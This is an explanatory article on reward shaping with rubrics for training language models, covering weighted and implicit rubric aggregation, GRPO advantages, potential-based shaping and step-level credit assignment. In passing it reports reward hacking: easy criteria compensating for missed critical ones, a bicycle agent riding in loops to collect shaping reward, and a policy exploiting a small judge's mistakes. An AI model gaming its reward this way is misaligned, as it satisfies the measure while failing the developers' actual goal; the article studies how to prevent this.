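# Reward shaping with rubrics: trajectory-level, step-level and staged rewards in place of a single total score

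## What is a rubric reward, and what does a single total score lose?

A rubric reward is a training signal for a language model, computed from a list of written criteria. During training, a second language model, called the judge, grades the model's answers against the criteria, and the training program converts the verdicts into a number. The higher the number, the more strongly the program reinforces the answer. Developers use rubric rewards where no program can check success directly, as in medical advice or open-ended research. They commonly add the verdicts into one total score and apply it equally to everything the model wrote. Reward shaping means changing when, where or in what form a learner gets its reward, to make learning easier. For rubrics, it includes grading an agent's whole course of work, crediting the steps or tokens that earned the reward, and changing which criteria count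 as training progresses.

### From written criteria to a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and generates an answer by sampling one token at a time. Each answer gets a reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of high-reward answers more probable and those of low-reward answers less probable. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs unit tests. In other domains, developers have usually trained a reward model on human comparisons between answers. This requires a large number of comparisons, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such models tend to overfit surface features like length and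 formatting.

A rubric replaces one overall judgment with many smaller ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement and defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that a grader can check independently of one another. In the finest-grained kind, which the paper calls atomic, the grader judges only whether each criterion holds, not how well. The paper also distinguishes rubrics for the final output from rubrics for the intermediate steps. The standard method applies atomic criteria to the final output.

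A training question in *Rubrics as Rewards* asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric has seven criteria. The two essential ones require the answer to apply the right formula, which gives 780 mEq, and to recommend about 150 mEq as a cautious partial correction. Three "important" criteria require it to explain why the correction is only partial, show the steps of the calculation and include the patient's own data. An optional criterion covers the meaning of the base deficit. The last is a "pitfall", or mistake to avoid, which here is failing to mention the risk of overcorrection.

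To turn the verdicts into a reward, the explicit form of aggregation takes a weighted average:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*. The value *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. Shan and Shao (2026) give the same kind of weighted sum as their basic definition of a rubric reward in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. A verifier is the special case with a single criterion.

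Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall avoided. On the bicarbonate question these add up to 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the safe dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer that only gives the formula and the safe dose and warns of overcorrection scores 0.55. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this as compensation, in which easy criteria can make up for the reward lost on a critical one, and says it can lead to reward hacking.

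In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, with its category labels, and returns one grade from 1 to 10 instead of separate verdicts to be combined by a formula. The training program then rescales the grade to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to tune weights, but there are no verdicts on individual criteria to inspect or reuse.

Gunjal and colleagues compared the two forms by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Larger models wrote a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini served as judge. In the main baseline, "direct Likert", the judge graded each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains over that baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians,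 and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Implicit aggregation did best overall, and they concede that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle".

The 31% gain may partly reflect a fit to one judge, because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench answers. The multiple-choice test is less exposed to this problem, and the gain there is much smaller. Direct Likert is also a weak baseline. In a further experiment with HealthBench prompts, it reached 23.9%, while letting the judge compare each answer with a reference answer, still without a rubric, reached 31.7%. Rubrics written without a reference answer reached 32.0%, and rubrics written from reference answers reached 35.9%. The criteria therefore helped on their own, but the reference answer supplied a good share of the improvement.

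The weights mattered little. The score was 37.2% with the full rubrics, 38.8% with the category labels removed, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. Covering a wide range of criteria seems to have mattered more than ranking them carefully.

### Four answers to one question

The reward reaches the policy through an optimization method, in most of this work GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper relative of PPO, an older method that trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. For each prompt it samples a group of *G* answers, scores them all, and uses the group's mean score as the expectation. The advantage of answer *i* is

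$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the answer's tokens more probable, a negative one makes them less probable. Two brakes keep each update small. GRPO clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, and it penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. With 64 sampled answers per question, DeepSeekMath's 7-billion-parameter model rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

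An answer's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the others in its group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that when nearly all the answers are right, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation of the scores shrinks and the advantages grow.

Suppose now that the policy writes four answers to the bicarbonate question, and that the rubric has just four criteria of equal weight.

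| Answer | Right formula | Calculation shown | Partial correction explained | About 150 mEq recommended | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | no | 0.25 | −1.41 |
| B | yes | yes | no | no | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | no | no | yes | yes | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.75 | +1.41 |

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.177, which give the advantages in the last column. Answers B and C meet different criteria. B calculates 780 mEq and stops there, while C is the only one of the four to recommend the safe dose, but it doesn't show where the dose comes from. Both score exactly the mean, so their advantages are zero and the update neither encourages nor discourages them. It favours D instead, although D never names a dose.

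*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that this problem is general. Whenever the rewards are summed before group normalisation, many different combinations of rewards map to the same advantage, and the update depends only on the sum. As one remedy, *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them. This keeps more of the distinctions, though in an example as symmetrical as this one, B and C would both still get zero.

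*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that a missed criterion lowers the total by exactly its weighted share, so an answer can earn partial credit long before it satisfies the whole rubric. This improves on a reward that is 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for everything else. But the optimizer gets no separate gradient for each criterion, and the total omits the pattern of failures across the group. *RISE-RL* (2026) recovers that pattern by multiplying each criterion's weight by the number of answers that missed it. In this example, the recommended dose would come first, with three misses out of four, and the training program could then direct guidance to it.

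A criterion also has no effect on the advantages when all the answers get the same verdict on it. If all four answers had used the patient's weight correctly, a fifth criterion about it, equal in weight to the others, would have raised the scores to 0.40, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.80. Each score's distance from the mean would have shrunk by a fifth, and so would the standard deviation, leaving the advantages unchanged. *RuACT* (2026) measured how often such agreement occurs in GRPO training on the medical prompts of *Rubrics as Rewards*. Over 122,768 observations of a criterion, every answer in the group failed the criterion in 25.19% of cases and every answer met it in 35.69%, so about 61% of the judge's criterion checks did not help distinguish one answer from another. Changing the weights cannot fix this, because a unanimous verdict cancels whatever its weight.

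### Repairing the total

These problems don't yet justify abandoning the single score, because developers can also compute a better one. The simplest fix is to stop an answer's other strengths from making up for failures on essential criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps the weighted sum but multiplies it by a gate that reduces the reward to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partially satisfies two or more of them.

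A gate can remove the training signal from a question. In the original rubric, both the formula and the dose are essential. A, B and D miss the dose, and C misses the formula, so all four would score zero. With equal scores, the question would contribute nothing to the update, not even the modest preference for D over A. A gate therefore suits a policy that already meets the essentials some of the time.

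A more ambitious repair comes from educational testing. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat the criteria like the questions of an exam and ask what the whole pattern of verdicts reveals about the quality of the answer. They call the method Rubric Response Theory. It assumes that each answer has a single underlying quality *z*, and that the chance of meeting criterion *j* rises with it:

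$$P(c_j=1\mid z)=\Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty *b*ⱼ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination *a*ⱼ sets how steeply that chance rises around that point, so a criterion with high discrimination separates better answers from worse ones more sharply. The method then finds the value of *z* that best fits both the verdicts and a prior assumption that quality follows a bell curve around zero. That value replaces the weighted average in GRPO.

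A small network estimates each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the prompt and the criterion's text, and the training program updates this network with new verdicts as the policy changes. Under the normal curve, a surprising verdict affects an answer's score more than an expected one, so the score drops a lot when the answer fails an easy criterion and rises a lot when it meets a hard one.

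Difficulty alone does not separate B from C. If the difficulties follow the pass rates in the group of four, the formula is the easiest criterion and the dose the hardest, and C gains from the dose exactly what it loses on the formula, so B and C tie again. But if the dose criterion also discriminates twice as sharply as the others, C's inferred quality is above zero and B's is slightly below. Difficulty is more useful for separating answers when rubrics are less symmetrical. On the medical data of Yazdani and colleagues, with discrimination equal for all criteria, difficulty separated 83.3% of the pairs of answers that met the same number of criteria. On the science data, it separated 39.3%.

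When used to train Qwen3.5-4B, the method beat GRPO with the ordinary weighted average by 1.7 percentage points in the share of criteria met, averaged over four datasets. Gains were larger, at 2.8 to 5.6 points, on medical and science criteria that the model had often missed before training. Versions that took difficulty from observed pass rates and held discrimination constant ended about level with ordinary GRPO, which suggests that the benefit comes from the information the network extracts from the criteria rather than from the statistical formula.

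However, the result is fragile. The method scored 0.2 points below ordinary GRPO with Qwen3.5-2B as the policy, and 0.1 above with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each condition had only one training run, and the confidence intervals cover variation between prompts, not between runs, so it is not yet known how much of the 1.7 points a second run would reproduce. The model also relies on the assumption that all the criteria reflect one common quality. A rubric that rewards both brevity and completeness violates this assumption, and Yazdani and colleagues suggest separate quality targets for rubrics with explicit trade-offs.

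The better-supported benefit may be a reduction in judging. The training program can use the same estimates of difficulty and discrimination to select which criteria to send to the judge. With half the criteria judged, the average score stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full judging. This reduction matters because judging was the slowest stage of training in every condition that Yazdani and colleagues timed.

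### One push for every token

A single total also loses the differences between parts of an answer, and a better total does not fix this. In its basic form, GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage. In answer D, the formula, the calculation, and the closing passage that should have named a dose but did not all get +1.41. Every token of answer A gets −1.41, so the update makes its correct formula less probable along with the rest.

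Over many samples, such errors tend to cancel, because correct formulas appear more often in high-scoring answers than in low-scoring ones. Longer texts need more samples for this to happen. If an agent makes fifty tool calls before it writes a report, three of them may determine its score, but the other forty-seven receive the same reward or blame. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts deserve the reward and which deserve the blame.

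*DeepSeekMath* already contained a variant that addresses this problem. A process reward model scores each reasoning step, and the training program normalises these scores across the group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. If three steps have normalised scores of +1, −1 and +0.5, their tokens get advantages of +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5 respectively. Training then discourages only the weak middle step, although that step's score also lowers the advantage of the first step.

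This variant gives credit after each step of an attempt instead of only at the end. The criteria can also change over the course of training, as the policy is updated. Gunjal and colleagues propose something of the kind as future work, with weights that put essential correctness first and bring in subtler qualities such as style or safety later.

A developer can change when credit is assigned within an attempt without changing when each criterion counts during training, and vice versa. Assigning credit to individual steps can leave the rubric unchanged and affect only which tokens receive the reward, whereas scheduling the criteria changes the score an answer gets. If only the formula and the dose counted at the start of training, each of the four bicarbonate answers would score 0.5, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. Once the other two criteria were added, the scores of the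 same four answers would range from 0.25 to 0.75.

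## When can the timing of reward change without changing the goal?

Rewarding an agent at each milestone gives it feedback before the end of a long task. But the extra rewards can also change which behavior gets the highest total reward, so an agent trained on them may stop pursuing what the developer wanted.

In the standard example, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) trained a simulated rider both to keep its balance and to reach a particular place. The rider received a shaping reward for progress towards the goal, and it learned to ride in a loop. On every lap it was rewarded for getting closer to the goal and received no penalty for riding away again.

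### The policy-invariance theorem

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to rule out such loops. Their method needs a potential function, written Φ, which assigns a number to every state. A state is the situation in which the agent chooses its next action. For a language model, it is the prompt and everything the model has written or received since. The potential usually expresses a rough estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, the training program adds the reward

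$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It has to be the same γ that the learning algorithm uses. Basic GRPO does not discount, so γ is 1 and *F* is the change in potential.

The theorem says that adding *F* to any reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential function. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, give a short proof. For an attempt that passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, the added rewards sum to

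$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the potential of the final state is zero, all that remains is −Φ(*s*₀), which was fixed before the agent did anything. The same cancellation works from any later state. Let *Q*(*s*,*a*) be the total reward an agent can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. With shaping it becomes *Q*(*s*,*a*) − Φ(*s*). Every action available in that state loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best.

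If the bicycle's shaping rewards had been differences of a potential, they would have summed to zero over each lap without discounting, because a lap begins and ends in the same state. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known bugs of this kind to shaping rewards that did not have this form.

The requirement that the potential end at zero is easy to miss in practice. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it also applies to attempts that the training program cuts off after a fixed number of steps. Each transition subtracts the potential that the previous one added, but an attempt that is cut off has no next transition to do this. Without the final zero, an agent that ran out of steps halfway through a task would keep its credit for getting halfway.

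Potentials may also change during training, which matters for anyone who wants to use a rubric as the potential and revise it along the way. Devlin and Kudenko prove that the theorem survives if the program takes each potential as it stood when the agent visited the state:

$$F(s,t,s',t')=\gamma\,\Phi(s',t')-\Phi(s,t)$$

Here *t* and *t*′ are the times at which the agent arrived in the two states. If a judge valued a state at 0.4 on arrival, the next transition must subtract 0.4, even if a newer version of the rubric would now give 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 would give the agent an extra 0.1 of reward unrelated to its work. Devlin and Kudenko tested the result with random potentials that never settled, and the guarantee held.

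Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that without further knowledge of the environment, any other addition can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens this result by treating potential shaping as a kind of gradient, by analogy with potentials in physics. A developer cares about only one environment, so *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that every non-trivial environment allows some harmless additions that do not have the potential form. A bonus without that form may therefore be safe, but Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee it.

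### A rubric with three milestones

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug. Unit tests give an outcome reward of 1 if the fix works and 0 if it doesn't. A rubric adds three milestones: reproducing the bug, finding the faulty function and writing a new test. The agent can follow plan A, which meets all three milestones and succeeds 40% of the time, or plan B, which only finds the faulty function before patching it and succeeds 60% of the time. Plan B is better on outcome reward alone.

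Now suppose the three milestones are worth *w* in total, or *w*/3 each, and the agent keeps what it earns. Plan A has an expected reward of 0.4 + *w* and plan B has 0.6 + *w*/3, so plan A has the higher expected reward when *w* exceeds 0.3.

| Total milestone weight *w* | Plan A, credit kept | Plan B, credit kept | Plan A, credit returned | Plan B, credit returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
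| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

In the last two columns, the milestones form a potential Φ, which is *w*/3 for each milestone met so far and drops to zero when the attempt ends. With *w* at 0.6, an agent on plan A receives 0.2 three times and then loses 0.6. Plan B wins at every weight. The row for 0.15 is also an example of what Forbes and colleagues prove, because a kept bonus of that size is not potential-based but still leaves the better plan ahead. But the developer would need to know both plans' success rates to be sure of this, and would then have little need for shaping.

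All this assumes that passing the tests is the whole goal. A developer who values a reproduced bug and a new test for their own sake may well want plan A. In that case, the milestones are part of the goal and should keep their credit. Without a verifier, the rubric is often the only statement of the goal.

Keeping the credit for milestones can be worthwhile even when they are only a means to the goal. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write shaping rewards for small agents in grid worlds. In one task, an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. It succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% of the time after up to three rounds of revision to the shaping reward. The risk that a bonus might distort the goal matters little when the agent almost never reaches it. Wang and colleagues state that their rewards do not guarantee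 policy invariance. Giving a bonus only once per milestone stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which trajectories the agent prefers. They consider bonuses given at every step more dangerous, because those can favour longer attempts or a delayed finish.

### Why the potential disappears in GRPO

The two kinds of credit have very different effects in GRPO with one reward per trajectory. All the attempts in a group start from the same prompt, and so from the same state *s*₀. With potential-based shaping, the reward of attempt *i* becomes

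$$r_i'=r_i+\sum_t\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=r_i-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every reward in the group shifts by the same amount, so the advantages don't change, as when all the answers get the same verdict on a criterion. Redesigning the potential cannot help, because the potential cancels out in the sum before GRPO computes the advantages.

For example, a group might have four attempts at the bug, two on each plan, with one success on each plan. The milestones are worth 0.6 in total.

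| Attempt | Reward, credit kept | Advantage | Reward, credit returned | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, succeeds | 1.6 | +1.30 | 1 | +1 |
| Plan A, fails | 0.6 | −0.56 | 0 | −1 |
| Plan B, succeeds | 1.2 | +0.56 | 1 | +1 |
| Plan B, fails | 0.2 | −1.30 | 0 | −1 |

When milestone credit is returned, the result is the same as plain outcome reward. Keeping the credit reinforces A's success more than twice as much as B's and reduces the penalty for A's failure. At this level, milestone credit can change the advantages only by making the totals measure something other than success.

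Potential-based shaping can matter only when each step has its own return. A step's return is the reward from that step to the end of the attempt, and shaping lowers it by Φ(*s*ₜ), the potential of the state in which the agent took the step. Attempts have reached different states by then, so the amount subtracted differs between them. In a successful attempt on plan A, the three steps that reach the milestones and the final step that submits the fix have returns of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. In a failed attempt, the returns are 0, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6. The submission that fails after three milestones gets the lowest return, which makes sense if the milestones had made success likely.

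On average, even this leaves the direction of learning unchanged. A policy-gradient method adjusts the parameters θ by the gradient of log π(*a*|*s*), the logarithm of the probability of the chosen action, multiplied by that action's credit. For any amount *b*(*s*) that does not depend on the action,

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s)\,b(s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=0$$

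because the probabilities always sum to 1. The potential therefore acts as a baseline, an expectation to measure the return against. A good one removes noise from the updates, so the policy needs fewer attempts to learn the same thing. (Dividing by a group's standard deviation disturbs this identity a little.)

Wiewiora reaches a similar conclusion in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* for older algorithms that store an estimated value for every state and action. A learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial estimates equal the potential. Trajectory-level GRPO stores no such estimates, so there are none for the potential to initialise.

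The benefit also depends on the program crediting each step with its full return, meaning the sum of rewards from that step onward. If each step were credited only with its own shaped reward, the step that reached a milestone would get +0.2, and the deduction that cancels this bonus would count only against the final step. The agent would then learn as if it kept the bonus, even though the rewards had the potential form.

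### A guarantee about the goal, not about speed

A bad potential slows training but doesn't change the goal. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, build on this. They use a small vision language model to judge which of two images of a robot's workspace is closer to the goal, then train a potential function on its answers. A small model makes more mistakes than a large one. If its judgments were the reward, the robot could learn to exploit those mistakes, but in a potential they only make the shaping less helpful. By the same argument, a small, fallible judge could supply milestone scores to an agent whose training uses step returns.

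The time lost can be considerable, though. Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid the best possible potential, the true value of every state. With this potential, the best action in each state has a shaped reward of exactly zero, and every other action has a negative one. The agent learned quickly when its value estimates started at 0 or 0.01. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 training steps.

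The size of the milestone rewards also matters. If the three milestones were worth 1.2 in total, the last step of a successful attempt on plan A would earn 1 for the fix and lose the 1.2 from the milestones, for a net reward of −0.2. Whole attempts would still be ranked correctly, but a learner could learn to avoid success early in training. Müller and Kudenko (2026) cap the potential at 0.9 for a goal reward of 1. The incentive to finish at the goal has to come from the original reward, because potential-based shaping cannot create it.

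Forbes and colleagues tested methods that keep arbitrary bonuses from changing the goal. One lets the agent collect bonuses throughout the attempt and subtracts them all at the last step, much like the returned milestones. Another fades the bonuses out before training ends. They tested the methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are so rare that agents need a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. None of the methods did better than keeping the bonus. Discounting also makes the final subtraction large in long games. With γ at 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 500-step attempt means subtracting about 150 at the end, so that the two amounts are equal once discounted. Undiscounted training of language models avoids this problem.

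### Moving reward and moving advantage

Two other methods also give steps different amounts of credit, and both are easy to confuse with potential-based shaping. One divides a reward that the attempt has already earned among its steps. The other keeps the reward unchanged and changes the advantage that GRPO computes from it.

| Operation | What the training program does | Sum over one attempt | Optimal policies |
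|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Adds each rise or fall in a potential to the step's reward | Shifts by the same constant for every attempt from one starting state | Unchanged |
| Kept bonus | Adds credit for milestones and never withdraws it | Grows with the milestones met | Can change |
| Redistribution of a fixed return | Moves parts of the final reward to earlier steps | Unchanged | Unchanged |
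| Reallocation of the advantage | Reinforces some steps more strongly than others | Conserved by some methods | No guarantee |

RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the best-known method of redistribution. It trains a recurrent network to predict the final return from the attempt so far, and each step's reward is the change in that prediction. If the predictions over four steps are 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, the rewards are 0.2, 0.5, 0 and 0.3. A final correction accounts for any error in the last prediction, so the rewards always add up to the environment's return. Because the total for each attempt stays the same, each policy's expected total does too, and the ranking of policies cannot change. For the same reason, redistribution has no effect on trajectory-level GRPO and is useful only with step returns.

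A judge that divides up the reward after reading the whole attempt can distort learning, a problem RUDDER avoids. If the judge gives an early step more of the reward because a later step went well, less remains for the later step's return, so that step gets less credit for having gone well. The rewards still add up to the right total, but learning from step returns no longer optimizes that total. To be safe, the reward for a step must depend only on what has happened by then.

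*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reallocates the advantage within an attempt after GRPO has scored it. It trains agents that answer questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. The training program elicits the agent's answer before and after the code runs. If the code turned a right answer into a wrong one, the code and the reasoning after it receive the final-answer advantage, and the earlier reasoning is not penalized. If the answer was right both times, the earlier reasoning gets the credit and the unnecessary code gets none. If it was wrong both times, the code is not penalized, so that the agent is not discouraged from trying tools on hard questions.

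### Why a conserved sum is not enough

Some reallocation methods require the steps' advantages to add up to what the attempt would have received anyway, as DRACO's conservation rule does. This gives a much weaker guarantee than the cancellation in the theorem, although the two look similar.

Reduce the bug-fixing agent to two steps. In the first it chooses plan A or plan B, each with probability one half, and in the second it carries out the plan. Half of all attempts succeed, so in a large group a success has an advantage of +1 and a failure of −1. Ordinary GRPO gives this number to both steps. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two actions and *s*₁ and *s*₂ the states in which the agent takes them, the expected gradient is

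$$g=\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla\log\pi(a_1\mid s_1)+A\,\nabla\log\pi(a_2\mid s_2)\big]$$

Suppose a single parameter, the log-odds of choosing A, controls the choice of plan. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to this parameter is +½ when the agent chooses A and −½ when it chooses B. The average advantage is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 for plan A and +0.2 for plan B. The expected gradient is ½·½·(−0.2) − ½·½·(0.2) = −0.1, so training moves the policy towards plan B, as it should.

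Now a judge reallocates the advantage. Plan A looks thorough, so when it succeeds, the judge gives +1.5 to the planning and +0.5 to the execution. When it fails, the judge gives −0.5 to the planning and −1.5 to the execution. For plan B, the two steps keep equal shares. The advantages in each attempt still sum to +2 or −2, and none has changed sign. But the average advantage for choosing plan A is now 0.4·1.5 − 0.6·0.5 = +0.3, while for plan B it is still +0.2. The expected gradient is now ¼·(0.3 − 0.2) = +0.025, so training moves the policy towards plan A, which fails more often.

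If δ is the amount that the judge moves from the second step to the first, the gradient changes by

$$\Delta g=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\nabla\log\pi(a_1\mid s_1)-\delta\,\nabla\log\pi(a_2\mid s_2)\big]$$

The two terms multiply δ by different gradients, so they do not cancel even though the amounts do. In the example, δ is 0.5 for every attempt on plan A and 0 for every attempt on plan B. At the second step the agent has already chosen its plan, so the deduction is the same for everything it might do next. It therefore acts as a baseline and averages out to zero. The extra 0.5 at the first step remains, with the same effect as a bonus for choosing plan A that is never deducted. Potential-based shaping would have given the same bonus and made the same deduction, but the return of the first step would have included both.

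To preserve the expected gradient, the average credit for each action in each state must equal that action's expected return, apart from an amount that is the same for all actions in that state. A reallocation rule can meet this condition if the judge accurately estimates how much each step contributed. The total credit for an attempt doesn't show whether the rule meets the condition.

*TACO*'s rule for hard questions is a deliberate departure of this kind. Code receives a share of the final-answer advantage when it turns a wrong answer into a right one, but no share of the penalty when the answer stays wrong, so this part of the signal favours trying the tool even where it seldom works. A second advantage, based on the difference between the two answers, partly offsets this by comparing a useless call with more useful ones in its group. The trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1%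 on twelve benchmarks, against 63.7% for the best comparable tool-using model, although the models also differ in their training data.

Kim and Yun (2026) discuss the missing guarantee in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can report which step of a proof first goes wrong. Kim and Yun give every step of a successful proof a score of 1. In a failed proof, they give the steps before the first error −0.05 and the rest −0.1. The training program subtracts the group's success rate from each score and adds the result to the advantage at the step's first token.

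In an appendix, Kim and Yun express these scores as differences of a potential, which they compute backwards from the end of each proof. Any list of numbers can be written this way. The theorem does not apply, because a potential function must give each state a single value, and here the same opening state gets −5 in a successful five-step proof and 0.35 in a failed proof with three sound steps followed by two bad ones. Kim and Yun describe the potential as a conceptual framework and disclaim any formal guarantee of optimality.

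The method still did slightly better than GRPO with outcome reward alone. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 57.1% of the competition problems in MiniF2F, compared with 55.7% for outcome reward alone, and proved 18.6% of the undergraduate theorems in ProofNet, compared with 17.4%. With 64 attempts, it led by 1.3 points on MiniF2F and had no lead on ProofNet. A variant that credited each step with its return solved 55.3% of MiniF2F with 32 attempts, no better than outcome reward alone. The reported standard deviations are as large as one point, so these differences are too small to show which form of credit works best.

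## What is gained by grading the whole trajectory and not only the result?

An agent that repairs software leaves a long record of the files it opened, the edits it made, the tests it ran and the replies it got. Unit tests grade only the final code. In trajectory-level scoring, a judge reads the finished record and grades how the agent worked against a rubric, for example whether it reproduced the bug before editing anything. This score, usually combined with the test result, is then the reward for the whole attempt.

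The agent keeps the bonus it earns from a trajectory score, so the score can change which plan it learns to prefer. Developers take that risk because test results alone often give every attempt in a group the same reward, and GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group.

### Ranking attempts with the same result

Suppose four attempts at a hard bug all fail the tests, which leaves every advantage at zero. A rubric with four equal criteria separates the attempts:

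| Attempt | Reproduced the bug | Opened the right file | Edited the right function | Re-ran the tests | Rubric score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | 0 | −1.34 |
| 2 | no | no | no | yes | 0.25 | −0.45 |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.75 | +1.34 |

Training now favors attempt 4, which found the faulty function but wrote the wrong fix. If later attempts find the function more often, some of them should pass the tests, and the test results can then provide the reward.

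Dividing by the standard deviation makes this signal less reliable than it looks. Scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would produce the same four advantages. If the judge's scores vary by a few hundredths from one reading to the next, the policy gets as large an update from that noise as from real differences in quality.

When some attempts in a group pass, the tests provide only a coarse signal. *Learning from Failures* (2026) points out that GRPO then gives every failed attempt the same negative advantage, however much of the work was right. Adding a progress score to such a group can also rank a failure above a success. In an example from *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), the progress score measures how much new ground an attempt covers per step. An efficient success gets 0.4 and a wandering failure gets 0.6. After normalization,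 their progress advantages are −1 and +1, the reverse of their test advantages, so the failure ranks first whenever progress has more weight than the tests. That paper's method avoids this by using progress only when every reward in the group is zero.

### How SWE-TRACE scores an attempt

In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) at the phone maker vivo train agents to resolve issues in code repositories. They apply a rubric to every group and use a margin to score successes above failures. They argue against relying on tests alone because tests cannot distinguish a direct repair from a rambling one, and flaky or incomplete tests sometimes reward the wrong patch.

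MiniMax 2.5, a large language model, writes a rubric for each bug in the training set, using the issue, the repository and other information about the task. Each criterion has a written rule, a structured description of its target, and a weight. Some criteria name the files or functions that the agent should find. Others specify the kind of edit it should make, an orderly sequence of locating, editing and verifying, or a reasonable number of steps. Han and colleagues then fine-tune a smaller model on these examples to write rubrics for new issues.

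Next they train the model that will do the scoring, which they call a process reward model. Its training data are pairs of attempts at the same issue. In some pairs, one attempt passed the tests and the other failed. In others, both are plausible, and MiniMax 2.5 prefers one of them after assessing the two against the rubric. A frozen judge supplies the labels, and the scoring model learns by minimizing

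$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(s(\tau^+)-s(\tau^-)\big)$$

where τ⁺ is the preferred attempt, τ⁻ is the other one, *s* is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the model scores the preferred attempt 0.7 and the other 0.4, the loss is 0.55. If it gives those scores the wrong way round, the loss is 0.85. The loss depends only on the difference between two attempts at one issue, which suits GRPO's comparisons within a group.

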